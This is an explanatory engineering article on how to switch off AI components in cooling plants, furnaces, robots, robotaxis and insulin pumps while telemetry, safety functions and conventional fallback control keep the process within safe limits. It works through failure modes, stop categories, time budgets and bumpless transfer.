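# Switching off AI components in cyber-physical systems while telemetry and conventional control keep running

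## The AI component and the control system around it

In a cyber-physical system, computers measure and control a physical process. Examples include factories, power networks, vehicles, buildings and many medical devices. Engineers call the process the plant, whether it is a chemical unit, a car or a patient. They call the hardware and software that monitor and control it operational technology, or OT. For decades these systems used conventional control, which is automation that follows rules engineers wrote explicitly. Many now also contain an AI component, a part whose behaviour comes from a trained model.

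People sometimes need to switch off the AI component because the plant may have changed since engineers trained the model, an attacker may have gained access to it, or the operators may distrust its output. The physical process continues without the component; heat, for example, keeps entering a building whether or not a model is computing how to remove it. Switching off the component safely therefore depends mostly on the instruments that keep reporting and the controller that takes over.

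### The parts of a control system

Cooling is a convenient example because learned models already influence live cooling equipment. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes models that tune cooling setpoints in very large data centres, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14 to 21 percent in one production data centre. Large buildings have similar machinery. Pumps push chilled water through coils, where it picks up heat from the air. The warmed water returns to a chiller, a refrigeration machine that moves the heat into a second water loop leading to a cooling tower outside. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues let a learned model run two chiller plants, one on a university campus and one in a complex with shops,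 restaurants, flats and a clinic.

The smallest unit of control in a plant like theirs is the loop. A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the temperature of the water leaving the chiller, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint (the target value) and sends a command to an actuator, the device that acts on the process, in this case the chiller's compressor. The water gets colder, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the same components in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023).

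The commonest rule inside a controller is the PID loop, short for proportional-integral-derivative. For a cooling loop, let the error $e(t)$ be the measured temperature minus the setpoint. The controller then computes its command $u(t)$ as

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

where the three constants $K$ are numbers that a technician tunes. Suppose the water is at 46 °F and the setpoint is 44 °F. The proportional term responds at once to the error of 2 °F. The integral term adds up the error over time, so even a small error that persists will eventually produce a large correction. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which damps overshoot.

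A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is a small industrial computer that runs such loops close to the equipment. It also handles timing and sequence logic, such as starting the condenser-water pump, waiting until a switch confirms flow, and then starting the chiller. The supervisory system sits above the PLC. In a building, this is the building management system, or BMS. The BMS in these plants runs a rule-based program called the Sequence of Operations, which determines which equipment runs and what setpoint each machine receives. The loops are therefore nested, with a slow loop supplying the target for a fast one.

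People watch and adjust all this through an operator display. A database called a data historian stores time-stamped values. Telemetry is the stream of measurements and status signals that feeds the controllers, the display and the historian.

The safety system performs safety functions, each of which brings the plant to a safe state when a dangerous condition arises. In the industrial form that NIST describes, it has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it is often independent of ordinary control, so that a failure there does not impair it. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants typically have such systems, while buildings rely on simpler devices. The University of Kentucky's *Sequence of Operation*, a specification for its own buildings, requires a low-limit thermostat at the chilled-water coil, hard-wired to stop the supply fan and close the dampers below 40 °F. ACHR News'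 *Software vs Hardwired Interlocks Part I* explains the value of hard-wiring with the example of a pressure switch in an air duct. The switch closes a contact, which energises a relay that cuts power to the fans. A software interlock adds a microprocessor to that chain, and the protection then depends on the microprocessor working.

On the cooling plant, these signals pass between the parts:

| From | To | Signal |
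|---|---|---|
| Temperature sensor | Controller | Temperature of the water leaving the chiller, e.g. 46 °F |
| Controller | Actuator | Compressor capacity or valve position, in percent |
| Supervisory system | Controller | Setpoint, e.g. 44 °F, and start or stop commands |
| Controller | Supervisory system | Readings and equipment status |
| Supervisory system | Operator display | Readings, alarms, setpoints in force |
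| Operator display | Supervisory system | The operator's own setpoints and choice of mode |
| Supervisory system | Historian | Time-stamped readings, setpoints and commands |
| Low-limit thermostat | Fan relay | An electrical contact, open or closed |

Engineers commonly sort these parts into the Purdue levels. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, local controllers such as PLCs at level 1, and the supervisory system and display for a single process at level 2. Site-wide systems such as the historian are at level 3, and office networks are at levels 4 and 5. According to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5. But a component's level is a poor guide to how much control it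 has over the plant. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a Google model that ran in the cloud and still controlled the cooling of several data centres.

### Four positions for the AI component

A better guide is authority: the technical ability of a component to change what an actuator does, directly or through a setpoint.

A model that only advises cannot change setpoints itself. It reads the telemetry and displays a suggestion, such as raising the chilled-water setpoint from 44 to 46 °F overnight, which the operator enters or ignores. When the model stops, the suggestions stop, but every signal in the table continues and the setpoint stays where the operator last left it. A value that suited a cool night may not suit the next afternoon, so the effects of losing the model appear gradually. They are worse if the operators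 have lost the habit of adjusting setpoints themselves.

Luo and colleagues' model wrote the setpoints. Every five minutes it took in 50 values describing the plant and returned 12 actions. At one site these included chilled-water temperatures between 40 and 52 °F, a condenser-water flow between 700 and 5,400 gallons per minute, and the number of pumps and cooling towers in use. The building management system ran its own safety checks on each action and could modify it before passing it on. The chillers' own controllers continued to track whatever setpoint they received.

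When a model in this position stops, the plant no longer receives new targets from it. The loops underneath keep working towards either the last target or one supplied by the Sequence of Operations. The main loss is efficiency. Luo and colleagues measured savings of about 9 and 13 percent at their two sites compared with the Sequence of Operations, so returning to it would raise energy use by roughly 10 and 15 percent. Each trial lasted three months, in the season between cool and warm weather, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the work as two field experiments rather than a broad and durable rollout.

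Switching off the model can also discard a correction it has learned for a sensor error, a loss that is easier to miss. In some instances during their trials, a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the master thermometer on the supply pipe, so a chiller setpoint of 45 °F produced water at 43 °F. The model learned to set 47 °F to get 45 °F water, but that correction existed only in its learned parameters. A rule-based program that takes over and sets 45 °F will get 43 °F water, and the plant will use energy on unneeded cooling until somebody recalibrates the thermometer.

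An AI component that commands the actuators directly takes the place of the conventional control loop. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a controller for a large data centre that learned a linear model of the temperatures and air pressures on the server floor and used it to set fan speeds and water flow in the air-handling units. Its developers compared it with local PID control. If such a controller stops, the actuators receive no further commands. A valve stays at its last setting, or a spring returns it to a default position, while the heat from the servers keeps changing. The plant has no temperature control until another controller starts sending commands. The time available for that depends on the system. A building with cold water in its cooling system warms over many minutes, whereas a car at motorway speed can leave its lane in a second or two.

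A model can also steer a plant without issuing commands or setpoints, by interpreting sensor data for other controllers. Engineers call a computed estimate that stands in for a physical measurement a soft sensor. Suppose a model corrects readings from the cooling plant's drifting thermometers, and the chiller's PID loop uses the corrected water temperature as its measurement. The model stops just after publishing 46 °F, and that value stays in the controller's memory. With a setpoint of 44 °F, the error stays at 2 °F. The integral term grows by $2K_i$ per unit of time, and the command climbs towards full capacity. Meanwhile, the real water temperature falls to 43, 42 and 41 °F, and keeps falling until the chiller's own low-temperature cut-out trips.

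This soft sensor would not appear on a list of components with authority over the actuators, but losing it does more damage than losing an adviser or a setpoint optimiser backed by a rule-based program. Soft sensors are therefore a good reason for owners to follow CISA's advice to inventory both their AI components and the other components that rely on them.

### Four acts that people call shutdown

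An instruction to "shut down the AI" could lead four people at the same cooling plant to do four different things. The BMS operator might withdraw the model's authority, by turning a switch so that setpoints come from the Sequence of Operations. A system administrator might halt the model's computation. A network engineer might disconnect the model from the plant's network, and the plant manager might stop the chillers and pumps. The results differ:

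| Act | Does the model still compute? | Can it still affect the plant? | Does cooling continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing authority | Yes | No | Yes |
| Halting computation | No | Its last setpoint may remain in force | Yes, if conventional loops remain |
| Disconnecting the network | Yes, on old data | Its last setpoint may remain in force | Yes, if conventional loops remain |
| Stopping the plant | Yes | Yes, as soon as the plant restarts | No |

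Withdrawing authority can happen without any of the other three, and the plants that Luo and colleagues used were in that state before the model took control. The Sequence of Operations ran everything by default. Once the model was ready, it began sending recommendations, but the BMS disregarded them until its operator flipped a switch. Before that, the model computed, the network carried its output and the chillers ran, but nothing the model produced reached an actuator. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for the liquid cooling of data centres, includes the same arrangement in its deployment plan as "shadow mode". The model reads live sensors and computes decisions, which the system only logs and compares with those of the existing controls.

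In the trials, the team alternated control daily between the model and the Sequence of Operations for three months at each site and compared energy use. The comparison needed the same measurements and records on both kinds of day, so telemetry and logging must have continued when the model was not in control. The trials are weaker evidence about sudden failures, because the handovers were planned and the model was in working order. Each handover changed the source of the setpoints at once, but the water and the building took longer to respond, so the team discarded the next two hours of data to keep the effects of one controller out of the other's results.

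Halting and disconnection are less reliable ways to remove authority. A setpoint stays in the controller's memory after the program that wrote it stops. If the administrator ends the model's process before anyone turns the switch, the chillers may track its last setpoint for hours, unless the BMS detects that new values have stopped arriving. Disconnection can also cut off more than the model, for example if remote alarms or an off-site historian share the same link. San Diego Unified School District's *Direct Digital Control (DDC) System for HVAC*, a specification for school buildings, requires that subsystems be able to run alone on the "last best available data" when a link is lost, which keeps the cooling on but with increasingly outdated data.

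Stopping the plant is the least selective of the four actions and creates its own hazards. In the mixed-use complex, it would have cut off cooling to a clinic. Unless someone had also turned the switch, the model's setpoints would have taken effect again on restart.

### The design goal

The preferred act is the withdrawal of authority. A model can also crash or lose its connection, however, and then nobody has time to turn the switch first. The design goal has to cover all three cases. From the moment the model is off, and without any contribution from it:

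1. Measurements still arrive. Every reading that a conventional controller, an operator or a safety function needs comes from an instrument or a calculation that works without the model.
2. The historian still writes records, including the time of the shutdown and the setpoints in force.
3. Safety functions still act at their usual thresholds and within the process safety time, which is the time between a failure and the harm it causes if nothing intervenes.
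4. Conventional control holds the process within its limits or brings it to a safe state, a condition in which the hazard is absent or acceptably small.

When the AI is switched off in the cooling plant, the thermometers keep reporting and the historian keeps storing their readings. The low-limit thermostat still stops the fan below 40 °F, and the Sequence of Operations supplies the setpoints. The goal does not include efficiency, so a plant that then uses 15 percent more energy still meets it. The plant with the soft sensor fails to meet the goal because its chiller loop depends on a reading that only the model can produce. Switching off the model violates the first condition and, within minutes, the fourth.

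The fourth condition offers a choice that some plants do not have. A chiller plant can usually either keep running on its rules or stop in an orderly way, provided the building can tolerate some warmth. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its conventional control must be good enough to keep it flying.

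## What controls the plant once the model is off

How capable a model's replacement must be depends on what the process does without control. Engineers have three terms for how a system behaves after a failure. A fail-safe system moves to a safe state by itself, like a fuel valve that a spring closes if the power fails. A fail-operational system keeps working at full capability, usually because a second controller can do the same job. A system in degraded operation keeps working, but more slowly, over a narrower range or less efficiently.

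Engineers choose between degraded operation, fail-safe and fail-operational designs for each function, so one building can contain all three. When the Sequence of Operations takes over a chiller plant from a model, the plant runs in degraded operation, which keeps the rooms cool but raises the energy bill. A fan that stops when its coil is about to freeze is fail-safe. Ventilation in an operating theatre has to be fail-operational, because surgery cannot pause while someone restarts the system.

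### Three ways to stop a machine

For machines that can stop, the international standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three stop categories by what happens to the power.

| Stop category | Power to the actuators | Motion while stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | Uncontrolled |
| 1 | On until the machine has stopped, then cut | Controlled |
| 2 | On during the stop and afterwards | Controlled |

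In a category 0 stop, a saw blade loses power and keeps spinning until friction stops it. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, part of a manual for its drives, warns people to stay out of the machine's zone while an axis coasts down. In a category 1 stop, the drive brakes the blade before power is removed. A category 2 stop suits a short pause because the machine can resume without powering up again. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes a category 2 stop in which a robot arm stays on its programmed path as it comes to rest. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from a sensor maker, rules out category 2 for shutdown in case of danger.

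Stop categories 1 and 2 need a working controller during the stop, so if a trained model was moving the machine and has failed, something else has to do the braking. The categories also don't cover a machine that keeps running under different control, which is the usual aim when someone switches off an AI component. A plant therefore needs a separate command to transfer control away from the model. An operator whose only stop button cuts power to the motors will hesitate to press it just because they doubt the model.

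### Plants that are not safe when they are off

Unlike a bench drill, a good deal of equipment can still cause harm without power.

Suppose a model adjusts the ratio of air to fuel in a gas-fired furnace, and when the model stops, the fuel valve and air damper hold their last positions. The mixture is then right only for the gas that was burning at that moment. If richer gas arrives, there is too little air to burn all of it, and the unburnt gas can collect in the furnace and explode.

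Shutting off the fuel removes that hazard, but the brickwork stays hot for hours. If the oil pump stops too, the oil standing in the tubes breaks down into solid coke and the tubes can overheat. The fans also have to keep running to clear unburnt gas before anybody relights the burners. The safe state of this furnace therefore has the fuel off, the air on and the oil flowing. The furnace doesn't need to enter that state when the model is lost, provided that a conventional ratio controller can take over. Such a controller raises the air before the fuel when the furnace needs more heat, and lowers the fuel before the air when it needs less. A glass furnace has even fewer options, because it needs heat for as long as it holds glass to keep the molten glass from solidifying inside, which can ruin the furnace.

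Aircraft designers plan degraded operation in steps. In an Airbus with electronic flight controls, the computers normally prevent the pilot from stalling or overbanking the aircraft. After certain failures, they switch to an alternate mode without some of those protections, and after further failures, to a direct mode in which the control surfaces follow the stick directly. Each step requires fewer working sensors but more skill from the pilot.

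The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 shows the risk of relying on people to take over. Ice blocked the airspeed probes over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to an alternate mode. The aircraft could still fly, but the crew, surprised and without reliable speed readings, pulled it into a stall. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected. No trained model was involved, but suddenly switching one off would leave a crew in much the same position. Human operators work as a fallback only if they are ready at that moment, and those who rarely take control lose the skill.

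Cutting power to a walking robot can make it fall. ISO, the international standards body, is drafting safety requirements for industrial robots that balance by active control and "could become unstable in the absence of power". *Robot Services*, part of Boston Dynamics' developer manual for its four-legged robot Spot, warns that abruptly turning off motor power will make the robot drop. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* therefore offers two stop levels. CUT removes actuator power immediately, as in category 0. With SETTLE_THEN_CUT, the robot tries to stop and sit down before power is cut, which resembles category 1.

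Two-legged robots are harder to stop safely. Industrial robot arms usually stop by braking their joints, but a humanoid with locked joints becomes a standing pendulum and falls over, according to RPTU's *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a German university project. Damping is a compromise in which the motors resist movement without trying to hold a posture. On the RBQ robot from the Korean manufacturer Rainbow Robotics, the emergency-stop button puts all joints into high damping, after which they accept no further commands. According to the manual, users should allow about a metre of stopping distance on flat ground, and more on slopes.

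Researchers are now using trained models for the stop itself. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) pairs a learned stopping manoeuvre with learned estimates of whether it will succeed from the robot's current state. If the estimated chance of success is low, the robot falls back to damping. This may well produce fewer falls than a fixed manoeuvre, but switching off every trained model on the robot also disables the learned manoeuvre, leaving only damping. The owner has to decide beforehand whether the stopping model stays on when the walking model is switched off.

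### Robotaxis that stopped in traffic

A car can stand still without falling over, which seems to make it an easier case, but two mass stoppages of robotaxis show that the consequences of stopping depend heavily on where the car is.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) described videos in which some cars stopped short of the crossing and others stopped in the middle of it, forcing drivers to swerve around them.

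City officials later gave figures for the disruption. Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, gives a similar figure for the number of robotaxis that stopped, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the local fleet at about 1,000, so many cars must have stopped more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

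The fallback failed even though the driving models still worked. A car in doubt was supposed to stop and wait for a person, which works when one car in a thousand needs help. During the blackout, hundreds of cars needed help within the same hours, and according to Axios, cellular networks went down too. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it has per car, so outsiders cannot calculate how many simultaneous requests the company could now handle.

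More than 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reprints a passenger's account. The car pulled away jerkily, turned a corner on the correct route and stopped. A message on the screen said to stay belted in and that staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button and reached an agent, who blamed a network fault. The door opened normally and the passenger walked away.

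Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, and that passengers were afraid to get out with traffic passing on both sides. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local media reports that people remained inside for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

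The cause remains unconfirmed. Police spoke of a system malfunction, and by early September 2026 Baidu had published no explanation. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), states that the cars lost contact with the company's cloud platform and that this triggered a "minimal risk" stop in the lane. It also mentions several rear-end collisions. If the account is right, a broken data link was enough to immobilise a fleet whose cameras, brakes and steering still worked. The commentary also describes a draft mandatory Chinese standard that would require the on-board system to carry out a reasonable response by itself when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

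Stopping in the lane keeps a car from driving when it cannot do so reliably, but it does not help the passenger stranded on the ring road or the patient in the blocked ambulance. A stopped car also cannot wait indefinitely, because once its battery is empty it cannot move aside even if its software works. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic over the holiday.

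A better fallback is to leave the traffic lane and park, as Waymo eventually told its fleet to do during the blackout. To pull over, the car has to detect a space at the kerb, gaps in the next lane and cyclists, and robotaxis rely on trained models for much of that perception. Conventional control can brake smoothly, and it can hold a lane briefly if it has a usable measurement of the lane's position. A robotaxi that has to reach the kerb after its main model fails therefore needs a second perception system, or at least a simpler model that does not fail with the first.

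### The time budget

Even a good fallback fails if it takes effect too late. The process safety time has to cover detecting that the model has failed, deciding to switch, moving the actuators, and waiting for the process to respond.

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{actuate}} + t_{\text{recover}} < t_{\text{process safety}}$$

Suppose a server room can warm by 6 °C before the equipment is at risk, and that with too little cooling it warms by 0.5 °C a minute. The process safety time is then 6 / 0.5 = 12 minutes. The model sends new commands every five minutes, and the control system treats it as failed after two missed cycles. If the model crashes just after sending a command that leaves the room short of cooling, it misses the first cycle at minute 5 and the second at minute 10, so detection alone takes ten of the twelve minutes.

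The other two minutes must cover everything else. Suppose the decision takes a few seconds, the valves take 30 seconds to move, and a standby chiller needs three minutes to start and deliver cold water. The temperature then stops rising about 13.5 minutes after the crash, when the room is 0.75 °C over its limit, even though every component worked as specified.

Counting missed commands is a slow way to detect a crash. The model's computer can also send a heartbeat, a small signal that it is still running, every ten seconds. If the control system treats three missed heartbeats in a row as a crash, detection takes 30 seconds instead of ten minutes, and the temperature stops rising at about minute 4. A heartbeat does not detect a model that is running but wrong, which is harder for the switching rule to handle.

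The designer can also gain time by having the model keep the plant further from the limit. With a margin of 8 °C instead of 6, the process safety time rises to 16 minutes, and even the slow detection fits within it. The wider margin reduces efficiency, because the cheapest operating point often lies near a limit. At Google, Gamble and Gao deliberately restricted their model to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed and accepted smaller savings.

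The calculation must use the fastest credible rate of warming. If heavier server load warms the room by 1 °C a minute, the 12 minutes become six, and the room reaches its limit before the second missed cycle. Many engineers add further margin by requiring the protective response to finish within half the process safety time.

Recovery is the easiest of the four terms to underestimate, because operating limits may prevent the equipment from doing what the fallback needs. To limit wear, Luo and colleagues had to avoid turning chillers on and off more than once every two hours. Suppose a model switches off a chiller to save energy and crashes ten minutes later. If the same limit applies to the fallback controller, that chiller may be unavailable for well over an hour. Either the fallback must be allowed to override the limit, or the model must never switch off the last chiller that the fallback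 would need.

In a fast system, there is no time to start a fallback controller after the model fails. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in a second, so its fallback controller has to be running already, with current measurements.

### The takeover step by step

Even in slow plants, engineers run the fallback controller in standby for another reason: it has to begin from the right output. A change of controller that causes no jump in the command to the actuator is a bumpless transfer. The calculation is short for a PI controller, a PID controller without the derivative term. Its output is

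$$u = K_p\,e + I$$

where $e$ is the error, $K_p$ the gain and $I$ the accumulated integral term. Suppose the model is holding a cooling valve at 62 percent open, the water is 2 K warmer than its setpoint, and the fallback controller has a gain of 5 percent per K. The takeover then goes like this:

1. In standby, the fallback controller reads the same temperature and setpoint as it would in service. Its proportional term is 5 × 2 = 10 percent. The arbiter does not pass its output to the valve.
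2. The controller also reads the command that actually reaches the valve, 62 percent, and works backwards to the integral term that would have produced it: 62 − 10 = 52 percent. It repeats this in every cycle, so the stored value follows the valve.
3. The arbiter switches the valve from the model to the fallback controller. At that instant the fallback's output is 10 + 52 = 62 percent, and the valve does not move.
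4. The controller stops working backwards and starts integrating normally. Because the water is still too warm, the output rises from 62 percent at a pace that its tuning determines.

Without tracking, the integral term might still hold 30 percent from the last time the fallback was in service. The output at the switch would then be 10 + 30 = 40 percent, and the valve would close by 22 points while the water is already too warm. If the integral term grows by one point a minute at this error, the controller needs 22 minutes to return the valve to where the model left it. The growing error would shorten that somewhat, but a plant with a 12-minute process safety time may not have that long.

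Letting the standby controller integrate without tracking the signal sent to the valve causes windup. The controller's output has no effect on the valve, so the error persists and the integral term keeps growing. At one percentage point a minute, it rises from 52 to 100 percent in 48 minutes, and the valve opens fully when the controller takes over.

The fallback controller should track the command that reaches the actuator, which can differ from the one the model requested. If a limiter had cut a request for 80 percent valve opening to 62 percent, a fallback that tracked the request would start 18 percentage points too high. Tracking the valve's measured position is better still, because it also reveals a stuck valve.

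Where the model writes setpoints and conventional loops do the rest, the jump appears in the setpoint. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, the model had learned to set 47 °F where a rule-based program would set 45 °F. With the gain used above, lowering the setpoint by 2 °F (1.1 K) immediately adds about 5.6 points to the output. Moving the setpoint by half a degree Fahrenheit a minute spreads the change over four minutes. Equipment that is either on or off can't be changed gradually. If the model was running one chiller and the rules require two, the second has to go through its normal start sequence, which the time budget has to include.

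A smooth transfer to the fallback controller is unsafe when the model's last command was dangerous. If a faulty model has closed the cooling valve to 5 percent, a fallback that tracks that command will start from 5 percent. One remedy is to limit the starting value. With a floor of 40 percent, for example, the valve jumps to 40 percent if the last command was lower, and the transfer is otherwise bumpless. Safety functions need no tracking, because a trip such as the one for high temperature goes straight to its fixed action regardless of the valve's previous position.

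### What a loop does when its supervisor falls silent

Industrial plants had a version of this problem long before trained models. For decades, refineries and chemical plants have let a supervisory computer write setpoints to ordinary control loops, and that computer sometimes crashed. Manufacturers therefore gave each loop a timer that restarts whenever the computer sends a new value. If the timer runs out, the loop switches to a simpler mode of operation, a response engineers call shedding.

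FOUNDATION Fieldbus, a digital standard for process instruments, includes such settings in its control blocks. A supervisor can write either the setpoint of a loop or its output, with a separate timeout for each. The engineer who configures the loop chooses in advance which mode it sheds to. For a cooling loop whose model last wrote a setpoint of 46 °F, with the valve at 62 percent, the main choices work out as follows:

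| Loop sheds to | What it does | Effect on the cooling loop |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Holds the last output | The valve stays at 62 percent whatever the temperature does |
| Automatic | Controls to a setpoint held in the loop | The loop keeps the water near 46 °F |
| Cascade | Takes its setpoint from another conventional controller | The rule-based program supplies the setpoint, e.g. 44 °F |

Shedding to manual suits a process that changes slowly and has an operator at hand. It would be a poor choice in the server room, because a fixed valve cannot respond when the load rises. Automatic is better, but it holds the model's last setpoint until somebody changes it. Cascade gives the most complete takeover but needs a second source of setpoints that is already running.

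Another setting determines whether the loop goes back to the supervisor automatically when it returns or waits for an operator to restore the connection. Automatic return is convenient after a brief interruption, but if a network link keeps dropping out, control can pass back and forth many times in an hour, and every exchange disturbs the process. The case for waiting is stronger with a trained model, because a model that restarts after a crash may be working from incomplete data, and somebody should look at its output before it regains control.

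These timers detect only when values stop arriving. If the model has crashed but a gateway program between it and the loop keeps resending 46 °F, values keep arriving and the loop never sheds. The timer should therefore depend on a signal that only a running model can renew, such as a counter that the model increases with each new calculation.

### Google's cooling control

Two documents describe how Google and its partners applied these ideas to a trained model that controlled real cooling equipment. In Gamble and Gao's 2018 account, Google's system used readings from thousands of sensors to choose a set of actions every five minutes. It discarded actions if its predictions about them were uncertain, and checked the rest against safety limits set by the operators. The data centre's control system then checked the actions against its own limits before carrying them out.

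Gamble and Gao list four provisions for leaving AI control: a switch to a "neutral state" if the AI violates a safety constraint, a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes, on-site rules as a backup, and a human override that takes precedence over the AI. Operators could leave AI control whenever they chose. Gamble and Gao do not define the neutral state or say how long a transfer took, so their account shows which functions the designers thought necessary but not how well those functions worked.

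The reported savings average around 30 percent against historical performance. If the on-site rules perform as they did before the model was installed, returning to them raises the energy used per unit of cooling by about 43 percent (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43). The electrical supply and the cooling machines need enough capacity for that increase. If the owner downsizes either because of the model's savings, it may be too small to run the plant under the on-site rules.

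Luo and colleagues used a similar algorithm. Their plant reverted to the Sequence of Operations automatically if the model violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or produced no action. The research team and the provider of the building management system could also each switch the model off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After a manual shutdown, the provider had to turn the switch by hand before the model could resume.

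In some cycles the model produced no action because the filters removed every one of up to 100,000 candidates. The model had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the measurements that would follow, and some of these conflicted. Facility managers had never before had to write their requirements down so exactly. The engineers then had to trace the conflict and loosen a constraint. While they did this, the plant had a controller that did not depend on their fix.

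The Sequence of Operations also violated the defined constraints, about as often as the model did. Some limits were too tight, and the team corrected them. Switching to the rules therefore does not by itself bring a plant back within its limits. The fallback controller needs testing against the same constraints as the model, including from difficult states that the model might leave the plant in.

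The fallback ran under favourable conditions in the trials. Engineers had tuned the Sequence of Operations while preparing the sites, and its rules ran the plant every other day, so any fault in them would have surfaced quickly. In a permanent installation, the rules might not run for a year, during which staff replace pumps, move sensors and change the building's use. An occasional scheduled day under conventional control would show whether the fallback still suits the plant. That day would use more energy than a day under the model, but the difference would be smaller in hot weather. In the trials, the model's advantage shrank in hot weather because the machines ran near full capacity under either controller.

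Public information about later systems adds little on this point. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, from March 2026, still bases its case for commercial cooling on the two building trials. It does not count Google's data-centre work as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it found no public primary source ruling out another kind of predictive controller. The distinction hardly matters for the takeover, since on-site rules can replace either kind of controller.

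### Insulin pumps

The same principle applies in automated insulin delivery, where the plant is a human body. A person with type 1 diabetes wears a sensor that measures glucose about every five minutes and a pump that infuses insulin continuously. An algorithm raises or lowers the flow based on the sensor readings. Most of these algorithms follow control laws that engineers wrote, some with parameters that adapt to the user, so they are only partly AI components in the sense used here. A fully trained model would hand over control in the same way.

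When an insulin pump's dosing algorithm fails, neither stopping the pump nor holding its last rate is safe. If the pump stops, the body runs short of insulin within hours and can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. If the pump holds its last rate, the outcome depends on what that rate was. Suppose the algorithm had raised the rate from the user's ordinary 0.8 units an hour to 2.4 because glucose was climbing after a meal. Three hours at the higher rate deliver 4.8 extra units. In a person whose glucose falls by 2.5 mmol/L for each extra unit, that is enough to lower it by 12 mmol/L, which could easily cause unconsciousness once the effect of the meal has passed.

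When the model is off, an insulin pump reverts to a preset schedule, called the basal rate, that the user and a clinician worked out in advance. This schedule supplies the insulin the person needs between meals, and people used pumps this way for decades before automation. Glucose control gets worse, and the user has to count carbohydrates and correct high readings by hand, but the basal supply continues.

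In OpenAPS, an open-source system that people with diabetes developed for themselves, the pump reverts to its basal schedule without any command. The controller never changes that schedule. It sends the pump a temporary rate, typically for 30 minutes, and replaces it as fresh glucose readings arrive. If the controller crashes or its radio link fails, the temporary rate expires and the pump returns to the schedule without needing to diagnose the failure. In the example above, the excess after a crash would be at most half an hour at 1.6 units an hour, or 0.8 units, which would lower glucose by about 2 mmol/L instead of 12.

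Rapid-acting insulin that the algorithm delivered before expiry keeps working for several hours, so a person can still go low after the pump has returned to a sensible rate. The pump cannot take insulin back out, so no actuator can shorten this recovery term of the time budget. The user can eat sugar, but has to know that it is necessary. When only the algorithm is off, the glucose sensor, trend display and low-glucose alarm keep working.

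Losing the sensor calls for more caution because, without readings, the system cannot track glucose trends or trigger glucose alarms. When readings are missing, the Omnipod 5, a commercial system, delivers the lower of the preset basal rate and its own recent automated rate. The lower rate is safer because too much insulin can incapacitate a person within an hour or two, while a modest shortage takes longer to do harm and leaves time to replace the sensor.

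## Which functions must not depend on the model

A fallback is useful only if whatever stops the model does not also stop the fallback. An insulin pump can return to its basal schedule when the dosing algorithm stops because the pump itself stores the schedule. If only the phone that runs the algorithm stored the schedule, a dead phone battery would make both unavailable.

Engineers call two components independent if the failure of one neither causes nor accompanies the failure of the other. A model can cause another component to fail, for example, by filling a shared disk so that the historian can no longer write to it. In a common-cause failure, one event disables both components, as when the battery they share goes flat.

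Redundancy, diversity and physical separation all help to achieve independence, but none of them guarantees it, and each can occur without the others.

- Redundancy means having more components than the job requires. Two thermometers of the same make in one pocket of a water pipe are redundant because either could feed the controller. They share a design and a location, and one leak into the pocket ruins both.
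- Diversity means doing a job in different ways. Suppose a trip acts only if an electronic thermometer and a mechanical thermostat in the same housing both detect overheating. The designs differ, but there is no redundancy, because the failure of either one blocks the trip.
- Physical separation means distance or barriers. Two identical controllers in different buildings, each running its own chiller, are separate. Neither can take over the other's chiller, and a faulty software update can stop both on the same night.
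- Independence can exist without any of these. Two identical dampers sit side by side in two air ducts, each with its own closing spring. If one spring breaks, the other damper still closes, although neither can do the other's job.

The dampers would still work if a spring broke, but a fire or a bad batch of steel could disable both springs and dampers. A claim of independence therefore needs to list the causes of failure it covers. For an AI component, that list should include the component producing wrong output, as well as stopping.

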